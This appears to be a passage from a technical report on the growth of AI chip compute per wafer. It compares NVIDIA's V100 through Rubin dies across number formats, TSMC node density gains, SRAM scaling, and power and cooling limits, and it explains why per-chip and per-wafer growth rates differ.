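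The die areas of the B200 and Rubin are less certain. An NVIDIA press release republished by SemiWiki describes the B200's dies as being at the reticle limit. TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, describes them as "near-reticle sized". NVIDIA also calls Rubin's two compute dies reticle-limited. Using the usual formula with a 3 mm edge loss, a wafer holds 60 dies of the H100's size, or 56 at the full 858 square mm limit. The last two columns could therefore be about 7% too high, which is small compared with the differences between formats.

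Assuming 40 working dies per wafer for every chip treats all five processes as equally mature. This is meant to isolate differences between the chips, but it overstates compute per wafer for any design on a new process. If Rubin's first wafers yielded only 30 sellable dies each, each wafer would provide 60 petaFLOP/s in BF16, just 20% more than a mature B200 wafer.

Rubin may also need silicon that the table leaves out. NVIDIA counts 12 chips in each Rubin package. Two are compute dies and eight are memory stacks, so the other two are probably input/output dies. Moving input/output off the compute die frees space for tensor cores, so part of Rubin's gain per compute die may have required more silicon elsewhere. The extra dies in the earlier example raised the number of wafers needed by 17%. If Rubin's two are similar and are made on a leading-edge process, its compute per leading-edge wafer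 would be about 15% lower than the table's figure.

Products that use the same die design can also differ greatly in speed. The version of the H100 for ordinary server slots has 114 active multiprocessors and a dense BF16 rate of 756 teraFLOP/s. The H20, which NVIDIA slowed down to comply with US export rules, has a rate of about 150 teraFLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's hardware data. A wafer of H20s would provide 6 petaFLOP/s, compared with 40 for standard H100s, so the year's average compute per wafer depends on the mix of products.

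Die area is usually the hardest figure to find for other companies' chips, but the reticle limit caps a die at 858 square mm, which sets a minimum for the compute per wafer of a single-die chip. Epoch AI lists Google's TPU v6e at 920 teraFLOP/s in BF16. If a single die does all of its computing, at least 56 dies fit on a wafer, which provides at least 34 petaFLOP/s at the same two-thirds yield. If the die measured 600 square mm, about 86 would fit and the wafer would provide more than 50 petaFLOP/s. AMD's MI300X runs at 1,300 teraFLOP/s, a third faster than the H100, but AMD builds it from eight compute dies on top of four input/output dies made on an older process. Comparing AMD's compute per leading-edge wafer with NVIDIA's therefore requires the areas of the compute dies as well as the package's speed.

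### How format and starting year change the growth rate

The annual growth rate is the total gain raised to the power of one over the number of years:

annual growth = (later rate ÷ earlier rate)^(1 ÷ years)

In 16-bit formats, a Rubin die is 2,000 ÷ 125 = 16 times as fast as a V100 die, and 16^(1/9) is 1.36. Since the dies in the table are all about the same size, growth per die is also growth per wafer. The rates up to Rubin are:

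| Starting chip | Years | 16-bit | TPP | Lowest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 9 | 1.36× | 1.48× | 1.73× |
| A100 (2020) | 6 | 1.36× | 1.55× | 1.96× |
| H100 (2022) | 4 | 1.19× | 1.45× | 1.72× |
| B200 (2024) | 2 | 1.26× | 1.87× | 1.87× |

Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate is used. Over five years, compute per wafer grows by a factor of 2.4 at 1.19× a year and by a factor of 29 at 1.96× a year.

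Growth in 16-bit compute has slowed sharply, from 1.51× a year between the V100 and the H100 to 1.19× a year since. Growth in TPP slowed much less, from 1.51× to 1.45×, and growth in the lowest-precision format hardly changed. NVIDIA has concentrated Rubin's gains in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. A Rubin die is 1.6 times as fast as a Blackwell die in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and NVFP4.

Compute per wafer has fallen in some number formats. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores, Aubrey gives 67 teraFLOP/s for the H100's generation, 80 for Blackwell and 130 for Rubin. Per die, that is 67, 40 and 65, so a wafer of Rubin dies provides slightly less of this kind of compute than a wafer of H100s. The 8-bit integer rate fell much further, to 250 trillion operations per second for an entire Rubin package, which is one-twentieth of Blackwell's dense rate and less than half of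 the A100's. These declines don't make Rubin a worse AI chip, but a growth rate calculated in an abandoned format would be meaningless.

NVIDIA can also trade speed in one number format for speed in another within a generation. Rubin CPX, a single-die chip that it announced in 2025, has a dense 4-bit rate of 20 petaFLOP/s, 14% more than one die of the standard Rubin. Patel and colleagues think the gain probably comes from removing some of the circuits for longer numbers.

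The starting year matters because progress has come in jumps. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit speed rose 3.2-fold in two years, or 1.78× a year. Starting the trend with the H100 instead of the A100 leaves out this jump and reduces the 16-bit growth rate from 1.36× to 1.19×.

Starting one generation before the V100, with the P100 of 2016, raises the growth in 16-bit compute per wafer to roughly 1.5× a year through Rubin. The P100 had no tensor cores and reached 21 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Larkin. Its die measured 610 square mm, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* reports, so about 84 fit on a wafer. The extra growth comes almost entirely from the one-time addition of tensor cores.

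Company comparisons often use different number formats for the old and new chips. Larkin credits the V100 with a 12-fold gain over the P100 for training, but this compares the V100's 16-bit tensor cores with the P100's 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain is about sixfold. NVIDIA advertised the H100 as six times as fast as the A100, and a factor of two came from switching to FP8.

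The headline of Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* is a more extreme example. Even dividing a Rubin package's sparse 4-bit rate by a P100's 16-bit rate gives a ratio of only about 2,400. The article does not explain the remaining factor of 17,000, most of which presumably comes from comparing a whole data centre with a much smaller system.

The choice of dates also matters over short periods. Epoch AI dates the B200 to its announcement in March 2024. From then to Rubin's launch in January 2026, the 3.5-fold gain in FP8 is 2.0× a year. Ending in September 2026, during the period when Rubin was due to ship, lowers the rate to 1.65×. For wafer estimates, the best dates are those of volume production for both chips. Over the nine years since the V100, a six-month error changes the 16-bit rate by only about two percentage points.

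The choice of starting product can matter as much as the date. Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 revision of the B200 on the same process, has a dense NVFP4 rate of about 15 petaFLOP/s per package, compared with the B200's 10. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 in this format but only 2.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra.

The growth identity works best with a format that developers use in both years. The H100 and Rubin both support FP8, and the gain between them in that format is 4.4-fold, the same as the gain in TPP. A fair growth rate is therefore 1.45× a year for a developer who already trains in FP8, and 1.19× for one who stays with BF16. The 1.72× rate includes a move from FP8 to NVFP4, which is clearer to treat as a separate gain than as part of the underlying trend.

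Even the 1.45× figure depends heavily on one chip, Rubin, which accounts for nearly all the growth since 2022. In FP8, a B200 die is only 1.26 times as fast as an H100 die, a gain of 12% a year. A forecast that extends the trend assumes that NVIDIA can make another jump like Rubin's.

### Why growth per chip differs from growth per wafer

Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of AI chips has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. This matches the growth in 16-bit compute per wafer from the V100 to Rubin, but only by coincidence, because Epoch AI counts a package as one chip however much silicon it contains, and its data for this trend end before Rubin.

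For the chips in the table, compute per package grew faster than compute per wafer. It rose 32-fold, from 125 teraFLOP/s for a V100 package to 4,000 for a Rubin package, or 1.47× a year. Faster dies account for a factor of 16, and Rubin's second die, which does not increase compute per wafer, accounts for a factor of 2.

Per-chip growth overstates per-wafer growth most in recent years, when NVIDIA moved from one die per chip to two. The per-chip trend of 36% a year would multiply compute by 3.4 in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, but 16-bit compute per wafer only doubled. Using the per-chip trend in the growth identity would overestimate Rubin's compute per wafer by about 70%.

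Silicon per package was also growing before that. AnandTech lists 552 square mm for NVIDIA's flagship 28 nm chip, 610 for the P100 and 815 for the V100. With two dies, each near the reticle limit, Rubin has about three times as much logic silicon as the 28 nm chip. TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* suggests that Blackwell would have twice the H100's price because it uses two dies of the same size, made on the same process.

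The mix of chips in Epoch AI's data also differs from the mix on TSMC's wafers. The data include gaming cards and small inference chips as well as flagships, and a simple trend gives a rarely sold model as much weight as one that uses hundreds of thousands of wafers. One of Epoch AI's 16-bit series also mixes speeds with and without tensor cores. It lists the H100 at 130 teraFLOP/s without them and the B200 at 2,200 with them. The separate tensor-core series, which lists the H100 at 990 teraFLOP/s, is the right one for this comparison.

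A trend measured in one number format can also miss the gains developers get by switching to another. In an earlier study of chips up to 2023, Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed had doubled every 2.3 years for nearly two decades. On average, the chips ran about 8 times as fast in 16-bit on tensor cores as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate, and developers who switched formats got it at once without using more wafers.

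## What a new process node adds in transistor density

A Rubin die does 16-bit arithmetic 16 times as fast as a V100 die of about the same size. By NVIDIA's count, it has about eight times as many transistors, the electrical switches that make up a chip's circuits. As a first approximation, denser transistors account for a factor of eight, and circuit design and clock speed account for the remaining factor of two.

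NVIDIA's dies are already close to the reticle limit, so the company can add tensor cores mainly by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre. Transistor density grew roughly 25% a year between the V100 and Rubin, but TSMC's published plans imply growth of only about 7% a year until 2029. A chip also may not have enough power to run all the extra transistors at full speed.

### How a node fits in more transistors

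Designers assemble logic from standard cells, ready-made circuits for simple operations such as checking whether two inputs are both 1. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates (the electrodes that turn transistors on and off). The original N3 process has a gate pitch 6 nm smaller than N5's, according to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. This reduction, from about 51 nm to 45 nm, fits 13% more gates into a row. Reductions in cell width and height multiply. If both shrink by 10%, a cell takes up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its old area, and density rises by 23%.

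A cell's height depends on the spacing of its wires and on the number of fins. In TSMC's transistors from N16 to N3, current flows through thin vertical fins of silicon, and the gate covers each fin on three sides. Adding fins makes the circuit faster because they carry more current, but it also makes the cell taller. If a new process gets more current out of each fin, designers can use fewer. For example, TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* reports that on N3X, the fastest version of N3, designs that needed a mix of three-fin and two-fin cells can reach the same speed with only two-fin cells and save 9% of the area. This method has a limit because a transistor needs at least one fin.

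With N2, TSMC replaced the fins with nanosheets, which are flat strips of silicon stacked one above another. Stacking lets a transistor carry more current without taking up more of the wafer. The gate surrounds each strip, which reduces leakage when the transistor is off.

A16 adds backside power delivery. On earlier nodes, power wires take up space that signal wires could use, because both run above the transistors. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer and connects them directly to the transistors. TSMC calls this design Super Power Rail. It saves more area than rival approaches but is also the most complex and expensive, according to Allcom's *TSMC’s 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*.

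TSMC also gains density through design-technology co-optimisation, in which process engineers and circuit designers change the manufacturing steps and cell layouts together to remove wasted space. N6, for example, kept N7's design rules, which limit the size and spacing of features, but a new standard cell raised logic density by nearly 18%, according to TSMC. Such methods help explain how TSMC can keep adding density without High-NA EUV lithography machines, which are newer and print finer features. None of its nodes through 2029 requires them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

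### TSMC's stated gains

TSMC describes each node by comparing it with an earlier one. In the table, logic density covers only the circuits that compute, while chip density is an average for a whole chip. N3E is the mainstream version of N3, and N2P is a slightly faster N2 with the same design rules.

| Step | Logic density | Chip density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
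|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 1.84× | no figure | +15% | −30% | 2020 |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | 1.3× | +18% | −34% | late 2023 |
| N3E to N2 | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% | late 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | no figure | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% | late 2026 or 2027 |
| N2 to A14 | 1.23× | about 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06× | about 1.06× | higher, no figure | lower, no figure | 2029 |
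| A16 to A12 | no figure | no figure | higher, no figure | lower, no figure | 2029 |

The N5 figures come from a 2019 abstract on TSMC's *Logic* page. The N3E figures combine a logic figure from TSMC with data from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*. Tom's Hardware also compiled the N2 figures. Most of the A14 figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC (2026) announced A13 and A12 in April.

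A13's density gain is easy to check because the node is an optical shrink, which prints the A14 design at 97% of its original length and width. The area falls to 0.97², or 94%, of the original, so density rises by 6%.

A designer who moves a circuit from N2 to A14 can either make it up to 15% faster at the same power, cut its power by up to 30% at the same speed, or get a smaller amount of each. Performance per watt rises 1.15-fold in the first case and 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43-fold in the second. Combining the two full gains would give a 1.15 ÷ 0.7 = 1.64-fold increase, which A14 does not offer.

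Sources differ on when A16 will enter volume production. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for mass production. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told reporters that A16 would be ready in 2026 but that he expected volume production to begin in 2027, depending on customers. Early volumes can also be small. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) reports, but N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

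### Why a large logic shrink becomes a small chip shrink

Recent chip density figures assume a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, according to Tom's Hardware. SRAM is the fast memory on the die itself. Analog circuits include those that exchange signals with HBM and with other chips. If the percentages describe the area of the old chip, the average gain is:

chip density gain = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ logic gain + 0.3 ÷ SRAM gain + 0.2 ÷ analog gain)

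Suppose that a chip of 100 square mm moves from N5 to N3E, and only the logic shrinks:

| Circuit | Area on N5, square mm | Density gain | Area on N3E, square mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50 | 1.6× | 31.25 |
| SRAM | 30 | 1× | 30 |
| Analog | 20 | 1× | 20 |
| Whole chip | 100 | 1.23× | 81.25 |

If an N5 chip's area is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, and only the logic shrinks, a 60% gain in logic density on N3E raises the density of the whole chip by 23%. TSMC's figure is 30%, possibly because it applies the 50/30/20 mix to the N3E chip instead. In that case, 100 square mm on N3E would have taken 50 × 1.6 + 30 + 20 = 130 square mm on N5, a gain of exactly 30%. Small improvements in SRAM and analog density could also explain the gap.

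Estimates from outside TSMC are similar. SemiAnalysis notes that N3's advertised density gain of 56% applies to one Arm processor core and expects most designs to get around 30%.

The problem gets worse with each node, because the circuits that don't shrink take up a growing share of the chip. In the example, logic falls from 50% of the area to 38%. If the next node shrinks only the logic, by a factor of 1.2, chip density rises by 7%. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) gives a similar example, a chip of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM takes up 17.6% of the chip on N16, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3.

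For an accelerator, though, the chip density figure can be too low, because NVIDIA puts more into each die when it moves to a new node instead of shrinking the die. An 800 square mm N5 die with the same mix has 400 square mm of logic. On N3E, that logic needs only 250 square mm, freeing 150. If the designer fills that space with logic and leaves the SRAM and analog circuits unchanged, the die has 1.6 times as much logic as before. If all three kinds of circuit grow in proportion, it has 1.23 times as much. Real designs probably fall in between, since extra tensor cores need at least some extra memory and bandwidth to keep them busy.

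### SRAM cells have stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit, normally with six transistors. The area of TSMC's densest cell has barely changed since N5:

| | N5 | Original N3 | N3E | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one SRAM cell, square micrometres | 0.021 | 0.0199 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

TSMC's paper on N2, with an abstract on TSMC's *Memory* page, gives an SRAM cell area of 0.021 square micrometres. Some articles give a smaller area, including Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, which was written before TSMC presented the node and put it at around 0.0175.

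N2 still stores about 10% more bits per square millimetre than the previous node, reaching 38.1 million. The gain comes from the surrounding circuits that read and write the cells' data. LaPedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that nanosheets have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, so TSMC could attach up to twice as many cells to each bitline, the wire that carries data in and out. Because more cells share each set of read and write circuits, those circuits take up less of the area.

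Saving area around the cells also has a limit. A square millimetre can hold at most 47.6 million cells of 0.021 square micrometres each, even with no other circuits. N2 already reaches 80% of that, so further savings around the cells could add no more than 25% to density, and any larger gain requires a smaller cell.

TSMC says A14 will raise logic density by 23% and chip density by close to 20%, which implies that SRAM and analog circuits together will become roughly 15% denser. That would be a clear improvement on their scaling since N5, which is a reason to treat the A14 chip figure with some caution until TSMC publishes the SRAM details.

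### Transistor density in shipped accelerators

Dividing a die's transistor count by its area shows how much density an accelerator really gained. The counts are NVIDIA's, halved for the two-die packages:

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 12 nm | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Transistors per die, billions | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 104 | 168 |
| Die area, square mm | 815 | 826 | 814 | about 800–858 | about 800–858 |
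| **Millions of transistors per square mm** | 26 | 66 | 98 | 121–130 | 196–210 |
| Gain over the previous chip | | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.2–1.3× | about 1.6× |

Transistor density rose less from the V100 to the A100, and from the A100 to the H100, than TSMC's logic figures, as the mix of circuits would suggest. TSMC advertises N7 as having three times the logic density of its 16 nm process, a close relative of the V100's 12 nm, but the A100 was only 2.5 times as dense as the V100. TSMC claimed a 1.84× gain from N7 to N5, and the H100 gained 1.5× over the A100. DV Hardware reported that N5 would reduce the area of a typical phone chip by 35–40%, equivalent to a density gain of 1.54–1.67×, so the H100's gain was slightly below that too.

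Multiplying claimed gains in logic density together can give a figure far from the density of any real chip. Angstronomics describes how people applied TSMC's claimed gains for N5, which ranged from 1.7× to 1.84×, to known N7 densities and arrived at figures such as 171 million transistors per square mm. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square mm.

The B200 has 23–32% higher transistor density than the H100, although both use processes in TSMC's N5 family. TSMC advertised N4P, a later member of the family, as only 6% denser than N5, so most of the gain has to come from the design. One likely contribution is that each B200 die connects to four memory stacks, whereas an H100 die has connections for six, and these connections contain few transistors for their area. The link between the B200's two dies uses some of the area this saves. NVIDIA may also have used smaller standard cells or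 more SRAM, which packs transistors tightly. NVIDIA gained about as much density within the N5 family as TSMC advertises for an average chip that moves from N5 to N3E. Analysts who attribute every increase in transistor density to the process will therefore overstate what the next node can add.

Rubin's figure of 196–210 million transistors per square mm is probably too high. It is close to the density of pure SRAM on the N3 family, about 34.6 million bits or 208 million transistors per square mm, but a whole die also contains much sparser analog circuits. NVIDIA's total of 336 billion transistors may include the two input/output dies in the package. If each of those measured 200 square mm, as in the earlier example, the average would be 159–168 million per square mm. The gain over the B200 would then be 1.3×, in line with TSMC's chip density claims for N3.

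An independent set of estimates supports the overall trend. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit takes up 40% of its 12 nm area on a 7 nm process, 22% at 5 nm and 14% at 3 nm, which correspond to density gains of 2.5×, 4.5× and 7.1×. Transistor density in NVIDIA's dies had grown 2.5× by the A100, 3.8× by the H100, and between 6× and 8× by Rubin, depending on what the transistor count includes.

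### Density growth from N3 to A12

TSMC now plans a new node for phones and PCs every year and one for AI chips every two years, according to Tom's Hardware. The nodes for AI chips are A16 and A12, both with backside power. Multiplying the chip density gains along the path to each node gives a projected total gain, which can be converted to an annual rate using the production dates.

The gain in transistor density is 1.15× from N3E to N2 and 1.07–1.10× from N2P to A16. N2 and N2P have the same density, so the total gain from N3E to A16 is 1.23–1.27×. TSMC has published no density figure for A12, but A12 will use the same generation of nanosheets as A14, so it is reasonable to assume that it improves on A16 by as much as A14 improves on N2, about 1.2×.

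| From N3E (2023) to | Chip density gain | Years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2025) | 1.15× | 2 | 7% |
| A16 (2027) | 1.23–1.27× | 4 | 5–6% |
| A12 (2029), assuming 1.2× over A16 | 1.48–1.52× | 6 | 7% |

If A12 is only 1.1 times as dense as A16, growth to 2029 would be 5–6% a year. A forecast that starts from Rubin should also account for its use of N3P, a later version of N3 that is 4% denser than N3E. An accelerator that moves from N3P to A12 therefore gains 1.42–1.46× in density.

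TSMC's nodes do not form a single sequence, so it is easy to count gains twice. A16 adds backside power to N2P. A14 shrinks N2 but keeps the power wires on the front. A13 and A12 both build on A14, so A13's 6% gain does not belong in a calculation for A12.

On TSMC's own figures, density growth has slowed markedly. N7 entered volume production in 2018. The phone-chip estimate for N5 and the 1.3× claim for N3E imply that chip density rose 2.0–2.2× in the five years to 2023, or 15–17% a year. Density in NVIDIA's accelerators grew faster, by 22–26% a year from the V100 to Rubin, but that period begins with the unusually large step from 12 nm to N7.

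Accelerators could again gain more density than the average for a whole chip. If a designer uses all the freed area for logic, the gains are 1.2× for N2, perhaps 1.1× for A16 and 1.23× for A12, though the A16 and A12 figures are assumptions. Together they give 1.62× by 2029, or 8% a year. Accelerators usually adopt a node some time after it enters production, so these gains will reach AI chips later than the dates in the table.

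## Energy efficiency and the power a wafer can use

A new process node can fit twice as many transistors into a die, but the die becomes twice as fast only if all of them can switch at full speed. Each switch uses energy and produces heat that the cooling system has to remove. Compute per wafer therefore depends on how many operations a chip performs per joule and how many watts each square millimetre of silicon can use.

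Energy efficiency and the power a wafer can use have both grown. A Rubin die can draw up to 1,150 watts, nearly three times as much as an A100 die of about the same size. The extra power accounts for roughly half of the growth in 16-bit compute per wafer from the A100 to Rubin.

### Switching energy and Dennard scaling

When a bit changes from 0 to 1, the circuit charges a transistor's gate and the wire leading to it. When the bit changes back, the charge drains away. One full cycle uses:

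energy = C × V²

C is the capacitance, which is the amount of charge the gate and wire hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage. For a whole chip:

power = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the chip's total capacitance, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of that capacitance that charges and discharges in each clock cycle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives 10% as a typical value for α. CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all modern chips use.

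Transistors generally need a higher voltage to switch faster, so raising the clock speed usually increases the energy per operation. If a 10% faster clock needs 10% more voltage, each operation uses 21% more energy and power rises by 33% (a factor of 1.1³).

For decades, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if every dimension and the voltage shrink together, heat per square millimetre stays constant. This is Dennard scaling. The table shows a shrink to 70% of the old dimensions, with and without the lower voltage:

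| | Voltage falls to 70% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Energy per switch | 0.34× | 0.7× |
| Transistors per square mm | 2.04× | 2.04× |
| Clock frequency | 1.43× | 1× |
| **Heat per square mm** | 1× | 1.43× |

In the first case, the chip has twice as many transistors, runs 43% faster and gets no hotter. In the second, it gets 43% hotter without any increase in clock speed.

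Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor that runs at a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, and even in an ideal transistor, leakage rises tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in the turn-on voltage. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older flat type, as many as the H100 has, would leak 520 watts. Fin-shaped transistors leak orders of magnitude less, but their supply voltage is still about 0.7 volts.

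Wires have improved even less. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and they now probably use more energy than the transistors. An H100 drawing its full 700 W and performing 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second uses 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic itself uses only about 0.15 picojoules. Sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and fetching one from external memory takes about 5.

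Estimates differ on how much more heat recent nodes produce per square millimetre. *Defying Moore* estimates that a circuit moved from 12 nm to 3 nm shrinks to 14% of its original area while its power falls only to 43%, so heat per square millimetre triples. For the step from 7 nm to 5 nm, its figures imply a 28% rise, which agrees with TSMC's claims for density and power. From 5 nm to 3 nm, *Defying Moore* assumes no power saving and gets a 57% rise, whereas TSMC's advertised 34% saving would limit the rise in logic circuits to about 6% at the same clock speed. If TSMC is right, Rubin runs hotter than Blackwell mainly because NVIDIA made it faster.

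### Power per die from the A100 to Rubin

The table applies the identity compute per wafer = energy efficiency × watts per wafer, again with 40 working dies per wafer:

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin at 1,800 W | Rubin at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts per package | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 2,300 |
| Logic dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Watts per die | 400 | 700 | 600 | 700 | 900 | 1,150 |
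| Watts per square mm | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.82–0.88 | 1.05–1.13 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Kilowatts per wafer | 16 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 46 |
| BF16 teraFLOP/s per die | 312 | 989 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| BF16 teraFLOP/s per watt | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 1.74 |
| **BF16 petaFLOP/s per wafer** | 12.5 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

For the H100, 1.41 teraFLOP/s per watt times 28,000 watts gives 40 petaFLOP/s. The B300 is the Blackwell Ultra chip of 2025.

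Calculating a chip's efficiency requires speed and power figures for the same version of the chip. Sun's comparison of NVIDIA systems lists the B200 at 1,000 W in ordinary servers and up to 1,200 W in the GB200 rack. The rate of 2,500 teraFLOP/s per package is for the rack version, so dividing it by 1,000 W would overstate the chip's efficiency by 20%.

Rubin has two columns because its power limit is adjustable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that the rating rose from 1,800 to 2,300 W, which allowed higher clock speeds and faster memory. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA now offers both figures as default settings on the same hardware and says the chip can reach its peak clock speed at either. The higher setting raises the power of a whole rack by 20% but sustained performance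 by much less. The voltage effect would explain this, because if power grows with the cube of clock speed, 20% more power allows only 6% more speed.

Because the dies are all about the same size, each gain in speed is the product of the gains in efficiency and in watts per die:

| Step | BF16 speed per die | Operations per joule | Watts per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1.75× |
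| H100 to B200 | 1.26× | 1.47× | 0.86× |
| B200 to B300 | 1× | 0.86× | 1.17× |
| B200 to Rubin at 1,800 W | 1.6× | 1.07× | 1.5× |
| B200 to Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.6× | 0.83× | 1.92× |

About half of the H100's gain came from extra power. Each B200 die draws less power than an H100 die, so the B200's efficiency improved by slightly more than its total gain.

From Blackwell to Rubin, BF16 efficiency rose by 7% at Rubin's 1,800 W setting and fell by 17% at its 2,300 W setting, so all or nearly all of the 60% gain in speed came from extra power. Rubin has 40% more multiprocessors, and Chu and colleagues report a clock speed up to 25% higher. Both increase power use, and the tensor cores do no more BF16 work per clock cycle than Blackwell's. They do twice as much FP8 work per cycle, and FP8 speed per die rose 3.5-fold. The FP8 gain came from 2.3 times the efficiency and 1.5 times the power at 1,800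 W, or 1.8 times the efficiency and 1.9 times the power at 2,300 W.

Memory power distorts this comparison. At 5 picojoules per bit, running the memory at full bandwidth would take about 320 W in a B200 package and 880 W in a Rubin package, assuming the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA originally announced for Rubin. Excluding that power, Rubin's BF16 efficiency would be between 1% below and 53% above the B200's. The figure is uncertain because NVIDIA has since lowered Rubin's bandwidth and newer memory probably uses less energy per bit. The power ratings are also upper limits, and a chip doing only BF16 work may stay below them.

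From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency and watts per die each grew by 14–19% a year, depending on Rubin's power setting. Together they produce the 36% annual growth in 16-bit compute per wafer over those six years.

### Liquid cooling and the room for more power

Chips at these power levels need liquid cooling. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on the package, and liquid flowing through the channels carries the heat away. For Rubin, NVIDIA narrowed the channel spacing from 150 to 100 micrometres, which gives the liquid more surface to absorb heat from. It also put liquid metal between the package lid and the cold plate. In Blackwell racks, air removes about 15% of the heat from the compute trays, but Rubin's trays have no fans.

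The flow of water a rack needs depends on how much the water may warm up:

litres per second ≈ kilowatts ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

A 220 kW Rubin rack that takes in water at 45 °C and returns it at 65 °C needs 220 ÷ (4.2 × 20), or 2.6 litres of water per second. If the water enters at 25 °C and still returns at 65 °C, the rack needs half as much. NVIDIA promotes 45 °C water because outdoor air can often cool it without a refrigeration plant. Most Blackwell operators still design for 20–30 °C water.

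Colder water also allows more power per square millimetre. Heat flows from the die to the water in proportion to the temperature difference between them. If a die may reach 100 °C, the difference is 55 °C with water at 45 °C and 75 °C with water at 25 °C, so the same cold plate could remove 36% more heat with the colder water. If a Rubin package could take at most 2,300 W with water at 45 °C, it could take about 3,100 W with water at 25 °C. Raising the power further would require better cold plates or fewer layers between the silicon and the liquid.

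Delivering the power is a separate problem, because losses in the conductors grow with the square of the current. Rubin's supply reaches the package at about 1 volt, so 2,300 W requires roughly 2,300 amps. To limit these losses, the Rubin board takes in power at 50 volts, where it needs 96 amps, and converts it close to the chip. At the 12 volts that Blackwell boards use, it would need 400 amps and lose 17 times as much power along the way. The current still has to be high over the last few millimetres, where doubling it would quadruple the losses unless the conductors improved. Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer, as TSMC's A16 does, helps reduce these losses.

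If watts per die kept growing by 14–19% a year, a two-die package would draw 3,100 to 4,600 W by 2030. The lower figure looks feasible with colder water alone, but the higher one would need a better cooling path. Planned 1-megawatt racks are weak evidence for either figure, since a rack can reach that power by holding more packages.

Operators may not want to use the extra power. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below maximum power to get more work per watt. NVIDIA also sells software that it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget by running them at efficient settings. Running GPUs this way takes more wafers for the same amount of computing, so forecasters should assume higher power settings if the industry is limited by wafers than if it is limited by power.

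### The 40% trend in energy efficiency

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. The most efficient chips at the time for 16-bit tensor arithmetic were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year.

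The efficiency of NVIDIA's chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown more slowly than this rate. At 40% a year, it would have risen from the H100's level in 2022 to 5.4 teraFLOP/s per watt in 2026, but Rubin reaches only 1.7 to 2.2, growth of 5–12% a year. In FP8, efficiency grew by 28–36% a year over the same period. The 40% trend is therefore much too high for a 16-bit forecast and somewhat high for an 8-bit one. It also leaves out the growth in watts per die, so it can't be used as the growth rate of compute per wafer.

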